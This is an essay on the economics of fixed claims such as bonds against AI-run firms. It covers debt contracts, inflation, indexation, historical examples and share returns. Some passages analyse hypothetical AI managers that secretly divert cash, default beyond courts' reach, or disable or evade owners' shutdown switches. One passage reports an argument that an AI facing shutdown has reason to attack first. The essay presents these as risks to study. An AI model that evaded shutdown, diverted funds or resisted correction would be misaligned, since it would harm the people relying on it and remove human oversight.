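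Hart and Moore prove that debt is best for firms where reinvested money earns as much as the original project and where earnings and liquidation value tend to rise together, but they also give counterexamples for other firms. In one, a firm's assets will earn 100 if the manager keeps them, while a creditor could sell them for 20, 60 or 100 with equal chance. The manager needs to raise 10. Under the best debt contract, the manager has to sell some assets when they would fetch only 60, which wastes part of their earnings. An option avoids this waste because the investor, who pays 10 for the right to buy the assets at 70, uses that right only when they would fetch 100.

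A share has no end date, which may be its greatest strength for someone who needs an income for decades. A creditor's leverage weakens as the chips wear out, but a shareholder also has a claim on the new chips the firm buys with its profits, as long as the manager buys them in the firm's name.

### When a debtor has little to lose

Even a manager that intends to pay may gamble with its creditors' money, a problem economists call risk-shifting. Suppose it owes 100 and can choose between a project that produces 110 for certain and a gamble that is equally likely to produce 180 or 0. On average, the gamble raises what the manager keeps from 10 to 40 but cuts what the creditors receive from 100 to 50.

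The creditor cannot solve this by raising the face value. Even if it took all 180 whenever the gamble succeeded, it would receive only 90 on average, so a lender that expected the gamble would refuse to lend 100.

Whether the manager gambles depends on what it would lose in a default. If it also values the firm's future at 500 and would lose that future by defaulting, the safe project is worth 510 to it and the gamble an average of 290. It will gamble only if it values the future at less than 60. Povel and Raith's threat of closure works for the same reason. A healthy firm with years of growth ahead is therefore a fairly safe debtor in this respect. The danger arises when the firm's prospects collapse or its assets are nearly worthless, and creditors who cannot follow its business may not notice when this happens.

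A mixture of claims can remove a manager's temptation to divert cash. DeMarzo and Sannikov's *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* models a firm whose manager can do so secretly. The best contract in the model combines a credit line, long-term debt and shares, some of which the manager holds. The firm covers losses from the credit line, repays it from profits and pays dividends only once it has cleared the balance. If the firm overdraws the line or misses a debt payment, investors end the project.

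Under this contract, a unit of profit raises the manager's expected income by as much as a unit of loss lowers it. If that amount is 0.4, the safe project is worth 44 to the manager and the gamble is worth 36, so the manager has no reason to choose the gamble. The credit line lets the manager's stake absorb losses gradually, instead of leaving the creditors to bear all losses below a certain point. But someone must still close the firm when the line runs out. If the investors prefer to negotiate, the manager's losses will be smaller than they should be under the contract.

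### Why would a debtor pay if nobody could force it?

All these arguments assume that a court will hand the assets over. AI-run firms might become too powerful for that, or might keep their assets where no friendly court can reach them. Governments have long borrowed under such conditions. *Other people's money* (Bersem, 2012) models a government that hides its true income and that no court can force to pay. Creditors cannot seize anything, but if the government repudiates its debt, its leaders lose office and the country loses a fraction of its output, for instance because nobody will lend to it.

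Even here, the best contract is a fixed payment. In good years the government pays the face value. In bad years it accepts a public audit and pays only as much as the threat of punishment can make it pay. If repudiating the debt would cost a government a tenth of its income, and the political costs are left aside, a government that owes 60 pays in full when its income is 600 or more. With an income of 500, it pays 50. Creditors therefore need to know how much the debtor would lose by refusing to pay, which may have little to do with how much it could afford.

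Today's AI developers would lose a lot by defaulting. Anthropic arranged almost $100 billion of chip financing between June and October 2026, and a default would make its next loan far more expensive. Lenders have kept lending, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. But a firm that can pay for its own growth has less to fear from losing credit. If it earns 5,000 and would lose only 1% of that without credit, the threat of losing credit can secure a payment of 50, the same as from the government that earned 500.

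A more ambitious hope is that AI systems would pay because they too benefit from the legal system. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems with human-level abilities should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law, they say, a developer has strong reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the developer's. The system can predict this, so it has a reason to attack first. If people and AI systems could trade, each small exchange would benefit both, and over time both would gain far more from keeping the peace than from winning a conflict.

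Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on a long series of ordinary trades to keep people and AI systems from destroying each other. They don't expect a contract alone to do this, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. People would therefore need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could, even if AI became better at everything, because AI systems might find their own time too valuable to spend on lesser tasks and hire people to do them.

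This protects bondholders less than it protects workers. When a debt falls due, the debtor already has the lender's money. It has a commercial reason to keep paying people who will lend more or supply something else it needs. Someone who has no work, lives entirely on interest and spends all of it can do neither.

AI property rights could help creditors more directly, because an AI manager that owned savings could pledge them. In Hart and Moore's example, a pledge of 100 held by a court would raise the payment the firm can support from about 60 to about 160. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that punishment cannot deter an AI system that owns nothing and already expects its owner to switch it off.

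Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends property rights for AI without assuming that people still have useful work to do. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says the other 49 American states do not vote to divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because everyone else would wonder who was next. He argues that AI systems would leave human property alone for the same reason, since each expects newer systems to make it obsolete one day, when it will need its own savings to be safe. Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where the new government confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%.

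Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that AI systems could draw the line elsewhere, protecting everyone who still produces something and cutting off those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that a system which is useful today may be useless later, so it would not want that rule either. This is a good answer if AI keeps improving and older systems cannot keep up, but it fails if developers can keep upgrading the same systems, because those systems would never end up like the people they had dispossessed. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, and Filan thought AI would probably be much easier to upgrade.

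The argument works better against the seizure of all human property than against a default on one bond, because firms default every year and property rights survive. A group of AI-run firms could respect the courts and still bargain a debt of 200 down to 60. If Assadi is right, people would keep their legal rights, and those rights would be worth about as much as Hart and Moore's model implies.

People also have some practical leverage while they own most of the world's land, power plants and factories. A firm that broke with the legal system would have to build its own power plants and factories, while its rivals could lease what they needed. But this leverage shrinks as AI-run firms buy or build more of these assets.

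### Devices that switch the machines off

Owners could also try to enforce payment without a court. Trammell and Ho imagine devices that would let owners shut off, redirect or destroy their machines, and compare them to the power to strike. Workers gained political power partly because they could withdraw their labour, and people whose labour is no longer needed could withdraw their machines instead.

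Investors who own the firm's machines could threaten to stop them until it pays. This is more believable than a threat to destroy the machines, which the investors would lose too. Suppose the firm earns 10 a day and owes them 1. Each day of the stoppage then costs the firm ten times as much as it costs them. They can wait, and they don't need to find anyone else to run the equipment.

Trammell and Ho offer the idea partly to take the principle to its limit, and they warn of "immense risks" in putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. For example, if 10,000 investors each hold a switch that can stop the same data center, and each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of going off through error or theft, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one will go off. An error would do little damage if each switch controlled only its owner's machines, but thousands of chips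 working on a single task are hard to divide this way. Requiring many holders to agree would prevent most accidents and make extortion by a single holder harder, but it would also slow the response to a real default.

The manager might respond by disabling the switch or moving its work to machines without one. Worse, Salib and Goldstein's analysis suggests that a switch meant to secure an interest payment could make a violent conflict more likely, because a system that might be shut down permanently has a reason to act before its owner does. A limited, reversible stop with a known price for ending it would give the system less reason to act first.

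Controlling the firm's income may be safer than controlling its machines. Customers could pay into a bank account, and the bank could take what the firm owes before releasing the rest to the manager. If the firm fell behind, the bank could hold back money for expansion while still paying for power and repairs. This would prevent some of the diversion that Hart and Moore assume, although a manager could still bypass the account by selling through another company.

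## What do inflation and rising interest rates do to a fixed claim?

A bondholder can receive every payment on time and still grow poorer. Inflation reduces what each payment buys, which hurts anyone who lives on the payments. Interest rates often rise at the same time, which lowers the price the bond would sell for and hurts mainly those who have to sell.

### Two separate losses

At 5% inflation, prices double in a little over 14 years, so a fixed payment of 80 then buys only what 40 buys today. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3% inflation and about seven at 10%. After 40 years of 5% inflation, the same payment would buy what about 11 buys today.

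Rising interest rates reduce the value of a fixed claim even without inflation. Suppose a bond pays 4 a year for 30 years and then returns 100. If new bonds start to pay 10%, buyers will offer only about 43 for the old one, the price at which it also earns them 10% a year. The thirty payments of 4 account for about 38 of this. The final 100 adds only about 6, because 6 invested at 10% would grow to roughly 100 over 30 years.

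The loss is smaller if the borrower repays sooner. The table gives the price of a bond that pays 4 a year and returns 100 at the end.

| Years until repayment | New bonds pay 4% | New bonds pay 6% | New bonds pay 10% | New bonds pay 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 79 |
| 5 | 100 | 92 | 77 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 85 | 63 | 19 |
| 30 | 100 | 72 | 43 | 13 |

A holder who keeps the 30-year bond still receives 4 a year, and without inflation each payment buys as much as before. The holder has lost the chance to earn 10 a year and cannot regain it by selling, since the 43 from the sale would earn only about 4.3 a year at 10%. But a holder who needs the money for an operation or a house must sell, and loses more than half of it.

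If yields rise because buyers expect inflation, the lower price already reflects the buying power they expect later payments to lose, so adding the two losses together would count the same loss twice.

Lending for a year at a time avoids most of the interest-rate loss, because the lender soon gets the money back and can lend it again at the new rate. But the lender's income then falls whenever rates fall. The best length for a loan therefore depends partly on whether AI will push interest rates up or down.

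### Would AI raise interest rates?

The 31% in the table comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more. In the simplest version, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how readily people postpone spending when saving pays better. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. With growth of 30%, the real rate would be 16% if σ were 2 and 151% if σ were 0.2, so the formula is a poor guide to how much rates would rise.

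Chow and colleagues point out that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who doubt they will survive have less reason to save. Bond prices could then fall without the growth that would help firms pay bondholders.

Using data from inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts covering 89 countries, they find that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But no country in the data has grown at anything like 30% a year.

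They also list exceptions. People save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers rates. The formula gives a real rate of 6% if everyone is sure of 5% growth, but only about 1.5% if that growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Rates might also stay low if AI keeps creating new things that people badly want, because extra money would still be valuable to them when they are rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth can take different forms.

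In a model built by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI lowers the safe interest rate to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, describe how AI could lower rates. It shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and those who rely on safe bonds expect to have less to spend later, so they save more and accept lower interest. People who lent for short periods would then lose income. Savings of a million that earn 40,000 a year at 4% would earn almost nothing.

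Andrews and Farboodi also studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. The simple formula predicts the opposite. Maresca's mechanism is one possible reason, but investors may also have expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which would not make an AI-run firm's bonds safer.

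Yet yields have risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run US real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Because they use three-day windows, they could miss pressure that builds gradually, such as borrowing to build data centers.

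Some investors blame that borrowing for the rise in long-term yields. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025 (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Brooks blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026).

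The 10-year US yield reached 5.34% at the start of October 2026, its highest since 2002. By late November it had fallen to 4.85%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). If AI has affected these yields, the effect has been only fractions of a percentage point.

Both sides could be right at different times. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026), optimism raises the real interest rate while the economy is building its new capital, and the rate is lower once the capital is in place. People who bought long-term bonds during the build-up would then have done well. But people living on interest should not have to guess correctly when rates will fall. A long-term bond whose payments rise with prices gives its holder the same buying power every year whatever interest rates do, provided the borrower pays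 and the holder does not need to sell.

### How inflation drove English lords out of fixed rents

English lords had lived on fixed rents long before they returned to leasing in the later Middle Ages. In the late eleventh and twelfth centuries, the greatest lords were content to lease out their manors, according to Schofield's *Conversion of rents in kind and in labour into cash*. But between 1180 and 1220, corn, livestock and the few other goods with surviving prices became two or three times as expensive, according to Harvey's *The English Inflation of 1180–1220* (1973).

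Prices rose by about 1.7% to 2.8% a year, which is slow by modern standards. But a rent that stayed the same from 1180 to 1220 lost between half and two thirds of its buying power. The lords took their manors back and began to run them through reeves.

Two manors of the abbey of Bury St Edmunds illustrate how inflation could reduce the value of a fixed money rent. Around 1200 Solomon of Whepstead leased both. For Ingham he owed the monks £23 a year and some hay, and for Elveden he owed deliveries of food twice a year. If prices trebled, the money from Ingham would buy what less than £8 had bought before, while the food from Elveden would feed as many monks as ever. During the twelfth century the abbey had reduced the number of villages that owed it large food rents to 16, giving up much of its protection against inflation.

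Harvey attributed the inflation to silver flowing into England. This interpretation dominated the field from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, according to *The English Economy in the Age of Magna Carta*, but opinion has been unsettled since. Other historians emphasise population growth, or place most of the rise in a few years around 1200, when people may have been eager to get rid of worn coins.

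Historians also disagree about how far inflation explains the lords' move to direct management. Harvey returned to the subject in 1974, using royal accounts to trace the spread of direct management, and saw rising prices as the main reason for it. But a lord whose rent had lost value could ask for more when the lease ended, and some leases were short. In 1160 the abbey let Elveden and Ingham for only twelve years.

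Inflation is a better explanation where lords could not easily raise the rent. Some tenants held land for life or passed it to their heirs, and neighbours came to regard old rents as customary. Royal courts were also giving more protection to people who had held land for a long time, so a lord who waited might never get his land back. Schofield also mentions rising population, which gave lords another reason to farm the land themselves, because it raised grain prices and meant more people were looking for work.

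Lords kept farming for more than a century after prices levelled off in about 1260, probably because grain was still profitable. Inflation does not explain why they continued for so long, since most could by then have gone back to fixed rents without much fear of losing buying power.

### When the government pays in full

A lord could hope to recover his manor, but someone who had bought consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, could only sell them at the market price.

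In *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), the economist John Maynard Keynes calculated that the real income of an owner of British consols in 1922 was half what it had been in 1914 and a third of what it had been in 1896. Higher prices caused most of the fall. By his calculation, the whole gain of the nineteenth century had disappeared, and the bondholder was slightly worse off than just after the Napoleonic Wars. In Germany, where prices were rising far faster, bondholders lost practically everything.

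Consols, a type of British government bond, were supposed to be the safest investment there was, and the law encouraged trustees to buy them for families who could not look after their own money. The government made every payment, so its creditors had no reason to audit anybody and no default from which to learn that something was wrong.

Keynes thought money had lost value throughout history because governments needed funds and because debtors had more political influence than creditors. An AI-run firm cannot print dollars, so in that respect it is a safer debtor than a government, but it would still gain from inflation. If a firm's prices and costs double while it owes the same 80 a year, the owners gain the purchasing power that the bondholders lose. If AI-run firms owed fixed sums to most of the population, they would have a strong interest in persuading governments to tolerate higher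 inflation, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will become more dependent on AI-driven business.

### Rents in grain

Indexation, tying a payment to a published measure such as a price level, protects a creditor without requiring a share of profits. England's Parliament tried a version of it in 1576, when it ordered the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, with Winchester and Eton, to take at least a third of the old rent on their leases in grain. The act converted this third into grain at a set price, 6s 8d a quarter for wheat. The tenant then either delivered that amount of grain or paid its current price at a nearby market.

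Suppose a college let a farm in 1576 for £12 a year, with £8 due in money and the other £4 as 12 quarters of wheat. Adam Smith, relying on the jurist William Blackstone, reported in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the grain third of such rents commonly brought in nearly twice as much as the other two thirds. At that ratio the college's wheat would be worth about £16, four times its original price, and its total rent would be about £24. That would buy about half as much wheat as £12 bought in 1576. A rent fixed entirely in money would buy only a quarter of the original amount, while a rent fixed entirely in grain would have lost nothing.

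The college only had to look up the market price of wheat, not check the tenant's harvest. The price clause in the Crawley lease of 1407 worked the same way.

A grain rent could still be hard on the tenant, because it rose after a failed harvest, when he had less to sell. The Crawley clause had avoided this by reducing the amount of wheat due when the price was high, but it gave the bishop less protection against rising prices.

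### When the debtor publishes the index

Argentina issued bonds whose payments rose with inflation, as measured by its own statistics office. From 2007 the office reported inflation of around 10% a year, while private economists estimated 20% or more. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its figures. If prices rise by 20% a year and the official index by 10%, a payment tied to the index loses a third of its buying power in five years and half in eight. A creditor who holds such a bond is therefore back to checking the debtor, and checking a whole country's prices is much harder than checking one firm's bank account.

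Growth-linked securities had a subtler problem. Argentina offered them to creditors who accepted a loss of about 75% when it restructured $94 billion of debt. Their terms appear in the London Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024). The securities paid for a given year only if inflation-adjusted GDP was above a level listed in a table and had grown faster than the table required. Holders then shared 5% of the excess, up to a cap on total payments.

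The statistics office, which came under the Ministry of Economy, had been measuring real GDP in 1993 prices. In 2014 it switched to 2004 prices. On the new basis, the economy grew by 2.93% in 2013. The ministry put the required growth at 3.22% and paid nothing.

The office had good reasons to update its method, and the IMF had been pressing it to do so. But the choice of method can greatly change measured growth. Argentina's growth in 2008 was 6.76% in 1993 prices and 3.10% in 2004 prices. The court observed that there is no "true" GDP, only estimates that depend on choices, and that the country controlled many of those choices. If the office had waited a year to switch, the securities would have paid for 2013.

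Investors sued, and the courts ruled that the wording of the contract required Argentina to adjust the table every year so that the result matched growth in 1993 prices. The official who had led the restructuring calculated that, on that reading, the required growth for 2013 was about 1.38%, which the economy had easily exceeded. Argentina owed the holders about €1.3 billion. The trial judge did not have to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith.

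A finding of bad faith might have been hard to get anyway. The Court of Appeal accepted that the law would forbid an arbitrary or improper choice of method, though the law would still let a debtor pick the cheapest of several acceptable methods. The Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case* reports that the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. The holders had already waited more than nine years when the Court of Appeal ruled.

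A creditor could reduce a government's gain from understating inflation by holding both its inflation-linked and its growth-linked bonds. If total spending in the economy rises by 25% and true inflation is 20%, real growth is about 4%. If the statistics office instead reports inflation of 10% and uses the same figure to adjust GDP, it will report growth of nearly 14%. The government then owes less on its inflation-linked bonds but more on its growth-linked ones. This protection fails if the office adjusts GDP with a different set of prices.

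It is simpler to choose an index that the debtor does not produce and to fix the method of calculation in the contract. Britain's inflation-linked government bonds remain tied to the Retail Prices Index, although the government now prefers another measure. Most AI-run firms would have little influence over a national price index. But a payment tied to the price of computing would be easy to manipulate if the firm's corporate group sold most of the computing.

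### Which prices should the index follow?

AI could make manufactured goods and many services much cheaper while land and energy become more expensive. A general price index would average these changes. Suppose people spend 60% of their money on the things that get cheaper and 40% on land and energy, the central bank keeps average inflation at 2%, and land and energy prices rise ten percentage points a year faster than other prices. Land and energy prices would then rise 8% a year while other prices fell 2%. After nine years, a fixed payment would buy about half as much land and energy, even though official inflation had stayed at 2%.

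The table shows how much a payment of 100 would grow over 20 years under different indices.

| What the payment follows | Payment after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed sum) | 100 |
| Average inflation, with spending shares kept at 60% and 40% | 149 |
| The cost of the original purchases, 60% goods and 40% land and energy | 226 |
| The cost of the original purchases of a household that spends 70% on land and energy | 346 |

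The second and third rows use the same prices but differ because an index with constant spending shares assumes that people buy more of what gets cheaper and less of what gets more expensive. That assumption is reasonable for many goods, but people cannot replace housing with cheaper electronics. The household in the last row would receive less than half of what it needed if its payment followed average inflation.

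Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-driven businesses will outbid people for land and energy. Someone who shares that worry should want an index of rents, electricity and food, weighted by what a household of modest means buys. Many separate landlords and power companies would have to report the prices, so that no large debtor could influence the index.

But such an index raises an AI-run firm's payments the most when the firm is least able to make them. Suppose a firm sells goods for 300, spends 100 on energy and sites, and owes 80. With the price changes above and the same output, it would have about 107 left in the sixth year before paying its creditors. It could still pay a fixed 80, but a claim tied to land and energy would have grown to 127. The firm might avoid the shortfall by selling more or using less energy, and a fast-growing one probably would. A landowner or power company would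 be a safer debtor for this kind of claim, because its income rises with the index.

### When prices fall

AI might also lower prices in general. Christensen and Rudebusch cite the chair of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, who has called AI "structurally disinflationary". Falling prices help the holder of a fixed claim only if the debtor can still pay. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year at a price of 1 and owes 80 a year. If all prices fall by 5% a year, 80 will buy after five years what 103 buys today, but the firm's sales will bring in only 77, which is too little to cover what it owes.

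A firm that increases its output by 5% a year would keep its income almost steady and could go on paying. So falling prices are much less dangerous when the debtor's own productivity causes them than when a competitor's does. The economist Irving Fisher warned in 1933 that widespread debt can make a fall in prices worse. Debtors sell goods and assets to repay their debts, the sales push prices down further, and the remaining debt becomes harder to repay.

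Full indexation would ease this problem, because the payment would fall with prices. In the example, the fifth-year payment would be 62, which buys as much as 80 did at the start and which the firm could pay out of its 77. But creditors often want protection against inflation without accepting lower payments when prices fall. Inflation-linked US government bonds, for example, have a floor that keeps falling prices from reducing the final repayment below its original amount. A government that issues its own money can afford that promise. If an AI-run firm put such a floor under its yearly payment, falling prices would again make it default.

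## How much growth would holders of fixed claims give up, and who would get it?

A fixed claim leaves all growth to someone else, even if the debtor never defaults and prices never rise. Suppose AI-run firms produce 100 a year after costs and owe people 20 of it. After ten years, the 20 will be about 15% of output if output grows by 3% a year, and about 1.5% if it grows by 30% a year.

The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. One guess is that an economy run by AI might grow by 30% a year.

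People who lend for short periods can recover some of the growth by asking for more interest when they lend again, but they fall behind the economy if they spend most of that interest. In Chow and colleagues' simplest formula, lenders earn 31% when the economy grows by 30%. To keep pace, a lender would have to lend out again $30 of every $31 earned and could spend only $1. At 3% growth, the formula gives a rate of 4%, and the lender could spend $1 of every $4.

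### When a plundered share pays more

Now suppose that people are entitled on paper to half of the firms' output, but the managers divert 80% of what they owe. People receive 10 a year at first, half as much as the fixed claim would pay. Unlike the fixed claim, this payment grows with output.

| Years from now | Fixed 20 as a share of output (3% growth) | Plundered share pays (3% growth) | Fixed 20 as a share of output (30% growth) | Plundered share pays (30% growth) |
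|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 5 | 17% | 12 | 5.4% | 37 |
| 10 | 15% | 13 | 1.5% | 138 |
| 20 | 11% | 18 | 0.1% | 1,900 |

The plundered share starts paying more than the fixed 20 after about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%. It takes longer to make up for the smaller early payments. With annual payments, the share's total passes the fixed claim's with the 44th payment at 3% growth and the sixth at 30%. A 60-year-old in a slow economy would therefore do better with the fixed claim, even if the share will eventually pay more.

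The example assumes that diversion stays at 80%, but managers who get away with it may take more each year. Suppose the fraction they don't divert starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth every year, to 18%, then 16.2%. At 3% growth, the payment falls by about 7% a year and never reaches the fixed claim of 20. At 30% growth, it still rises by 17% a year and overtakes the fixed claim in less than five years.

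If output grows at a rate g and the honest fraction shrinks at a rate d, the share's payment changes by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − d) each year. The share eventually pays more than the fixed claim only if this factor is greater than 1. The honest fraction can therefore shrink by at most 2.9% a year at 3% growth, and by up to 23% a year at 30% growth.

If it shrank by 25% a year in the fast economy, shareholders would receive about 8 after ten years, even though output had grown nearly fourteenfold. Managers would struggle to explain such a payment, because so many new data centers and power plants would be hard to hide. Shareholders might act before diversion got that far, if they still had the power to.

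Diversion of 80% is meant as a very bad case. The comparison also assumes that managers who plunder their shareholders keep paying their bondholders, which they will do only if they have something to lose by defaulting.

### Land revenue fixed for ever in Bengal

Governments and landlords have given up growth in this way for more than a century at a time. In 1793 Lord Cornwallis, the British governor-general in India, fixed the land tax in Bengal permanently. The landowners who paid it, the zamindars, would keep any increase in their rents, which Britain hoped would encourage them to bring more land under cultivation. If they fell behind on the tax, even after a bad harvest, the government would sell their land.

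The government got a well-secured fixed claim but gave up a lot of growth in exchange. In the late 1930s the Land Revenue Commission, Bengal, an official inquiry, put the original tax at 25.7 million rupees out of 28.5 million in rents, or 90%. Rents had since risen to about 120 million, so a tax that stayed at 25.7 million would have fallen to about 21% of rents.

Nagar (2026) disputes the 90% figure in *The Myth of Extractive Indian Landlordism*. He estimates that the zamindars collected about 53 million rupees in rent and paid about 20 million in tax, so the government's share was closer to a third. He estimates that this share fell to about a sixth by the 1930s. That is a smaller decline, but the government still missed nearly all of the increase in rent.

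Some of that increase might never have happened under a tax that rose with rents, since the zamindars would have had less reason to clear land. In the Land Revenue Commission's figures for Bengal, the government collected about 0.92 rupees per cultivated acre where the tax was permanent and 1.25 where it could revise the tax from time to time. By this rough measure, a revisable tax would have raised about a third more. The government collected 3.11 rupees per acre on land it managed itself, but some of that was ordinary rent.

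The zamindars then made the same bargain with their tenants. The settlement left them free to raise rents and evict people, according to Banglapedia's *Permanent Settlement, The*. But Nagar finds that they mostly granted permanent leases at fixed money rents, which the courts enforced. He estimates from 2,637 recorded rents that the average was about 2.8 rupees an acre in the 1790s and 3.3 in the 1930s. Crop prices had risen so much by then that permanent tenants were paying less than 7% of what their land produced.

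Nagar compares the zamindars' rents to bonds. As long as the rent was paid, a zamindar could live far from the land and know nothing about it. The permanent tenants kept what was left after rent, and could sublet at market rates. By 1880 the tenants' interest in the land was worth more than the zamindars'.

The zamindars' loss benefited millions of peasants, but not the poorest. In an example based on 1930s prices, six acres produce crops worth 300 rupees. The zamindar gets 11 rupees and the intermediate landlords get 31.5. The permanent tenants below them get 207.5, partly as payment for their own work. Two sharecroppers, who have no permanent rights and give up half their crops, keep 25 each.

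### Irish middlemen

In Ireland, the gain often went to people who did not farm the land. The Oxford Companion to Irish History (2002) defines middlemen as tenants who leased large properties for long periods and sublet them for shorter ones at higher rents. The rent they paid was fixed, but they could charge more each time a sublease ended.

A growing population and, until 1815, high farm prices made subletting very profitable. Some subtenants sublet in turn, and the estates of Trinity College, Dublin, had three or four layers of middlemen, according to the encyclopedia article *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*. *TCD's Forgotten Tenantry*, in the Dublin Review of Books, describes the Horgans, a farming family in Kerry who paid rent to a local landlord, himself part of a chain of middlemen between them and the college.

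The college also let buildings on 40-year leases and renewed them. In 1883 the Attorney General for Ireland told Parliament that some middlemen would have held their property at the old rents for at least 88 years by the time their current leases ended (Hansard). If market rents had risen by only 1% a year, a property let for £100 a year at the start would have been worth £240 a year by the end. The middleman would then have been collecting the extra £140 a year from the people living there.

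Whoever pays the fixed rent and charges the market price therefore keeps the difference, and the person at the end of the chain pays no less. If people held fixed claims on AI-run firms and also had to buy from them, they could receive a payment set long ago, as the college did, while paying current market prices, as the subtenants did.

### What have shares and bonds returned?

Shares have usually paid much more than bonds over long periods. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton calculate in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025, while long-term bonds returned 1.6%. A dollar invested in shares grew to $3,296 in buying power, and a dollar in bonds to $7.50.

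These totals assume that the investor reinvests every payment, which someone living on the income cannot do. If the investor had instead spent 4% of the holding at the end of each year, the dollar in shares would have grown to about $19, and the dollar in bonds would have shrunk to about 4 cents. Unexpected inflation accounts for part of the bondholder's poor result.

Dimson and colleagues also find that shares did best in all 21 countries with an unbroken record since 1900. The 21 exclude countries such as Russia, where a revolution interrupted the record and investors lost everything. Even elsewhere, shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% of their real value several times.

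The high average return on shares comes from very few companies. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) studied nearly 30,000 US stocks listed between 1926 and 2025. Together they earned shareholders $91 trillion more than Treasury bills (short-term government debt) would have. Just 46 companies made half of this, and fewer than 4% of companies made all of it. The gains and losses of the rest cancelled out. The median stock lost 6.9% over its time on the market.

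The pattern also holds worldwide, where 2.4% of companies made all of the net gains between 1991 and 2020, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*. Gains have also become more concentrated. Bessembinder finds that 13 US companies made half of the net gains between 2017 and 2025, and Nvidia alone made about 9%.

An investor who picked 100 companies at random from the whole century would have had an 85% chance of missing all 46 of the biggest winners. Someone who swaps shares in a single AI-run firm for its bonds will therefore usually give up little growth, and may even come out ahead, but will occasionally give up a very large gain. Swapping a fund of all listed companies for bonds always means giving up the biggest winners, because the fund holds them all.

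A fund of listed companies also misses any growth before a company sells shares to the public. If AI companies stay private until they are very large, most of their growth could go to founders, employees and early investors, and the long record of returns on listed shares would overstate what ordinary people can expect to earn.

### Who would hold the rest?

If a whole population swaps its shares for bonds, someone else has to take the residual, which is what remains after the fixed claims are paid, and it matters a great deal who that is. A single household can make the same swap without changing much, because another investor takes over its shares.

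The growth that holders of fixed claims give up might go to a minority of people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that humans will still own capital after wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. On this view, the danger is that a few people will own nearly everything. Moving everyone else into bonds would make that worse, since the remaining shareholders would receive all of the growth.

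The state could tax the residual and share out the revenue. After ten years of 30% growth, output in the example is 1,379. A tax of a quarter on what remains after the fixed 20 would raise about 340, which is 17 times the fixed payment. If the firms hid 80% of their output from the tax office, the tax would still raise about 64. People with fixed claims could then also receive a share of the growth as citizens, for as long as the government was willing to keep taxing the firms.

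The firms could also keep the residual for themselves by buying back their shares and paying for them with bonds. Company law generally requires some outside shareholder, but a foundation with no owners could fill that role. The AI managers would then decide what to do with all the growth, and as long as they paid the 20 a year, no person would have a financial claim to anything more. Nearly the same thing can happen while people still hold shares, if a firm retains its earnings, never pays a dividend, and has a manager its shareholders cannot replace.

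Finally, AI systems might own the residual openly, if the law let them hold property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing their income at more than 50% and giving the money to people. It also argues that there is no competitive reason to let AI systems own capital, because a person can compete just as well by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and return it. That seems right if the system does what its owner wants, but a system with other aims may decide how the money is used even though its owner holds the legal title.

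### Could shareholders keep their part of the economy?

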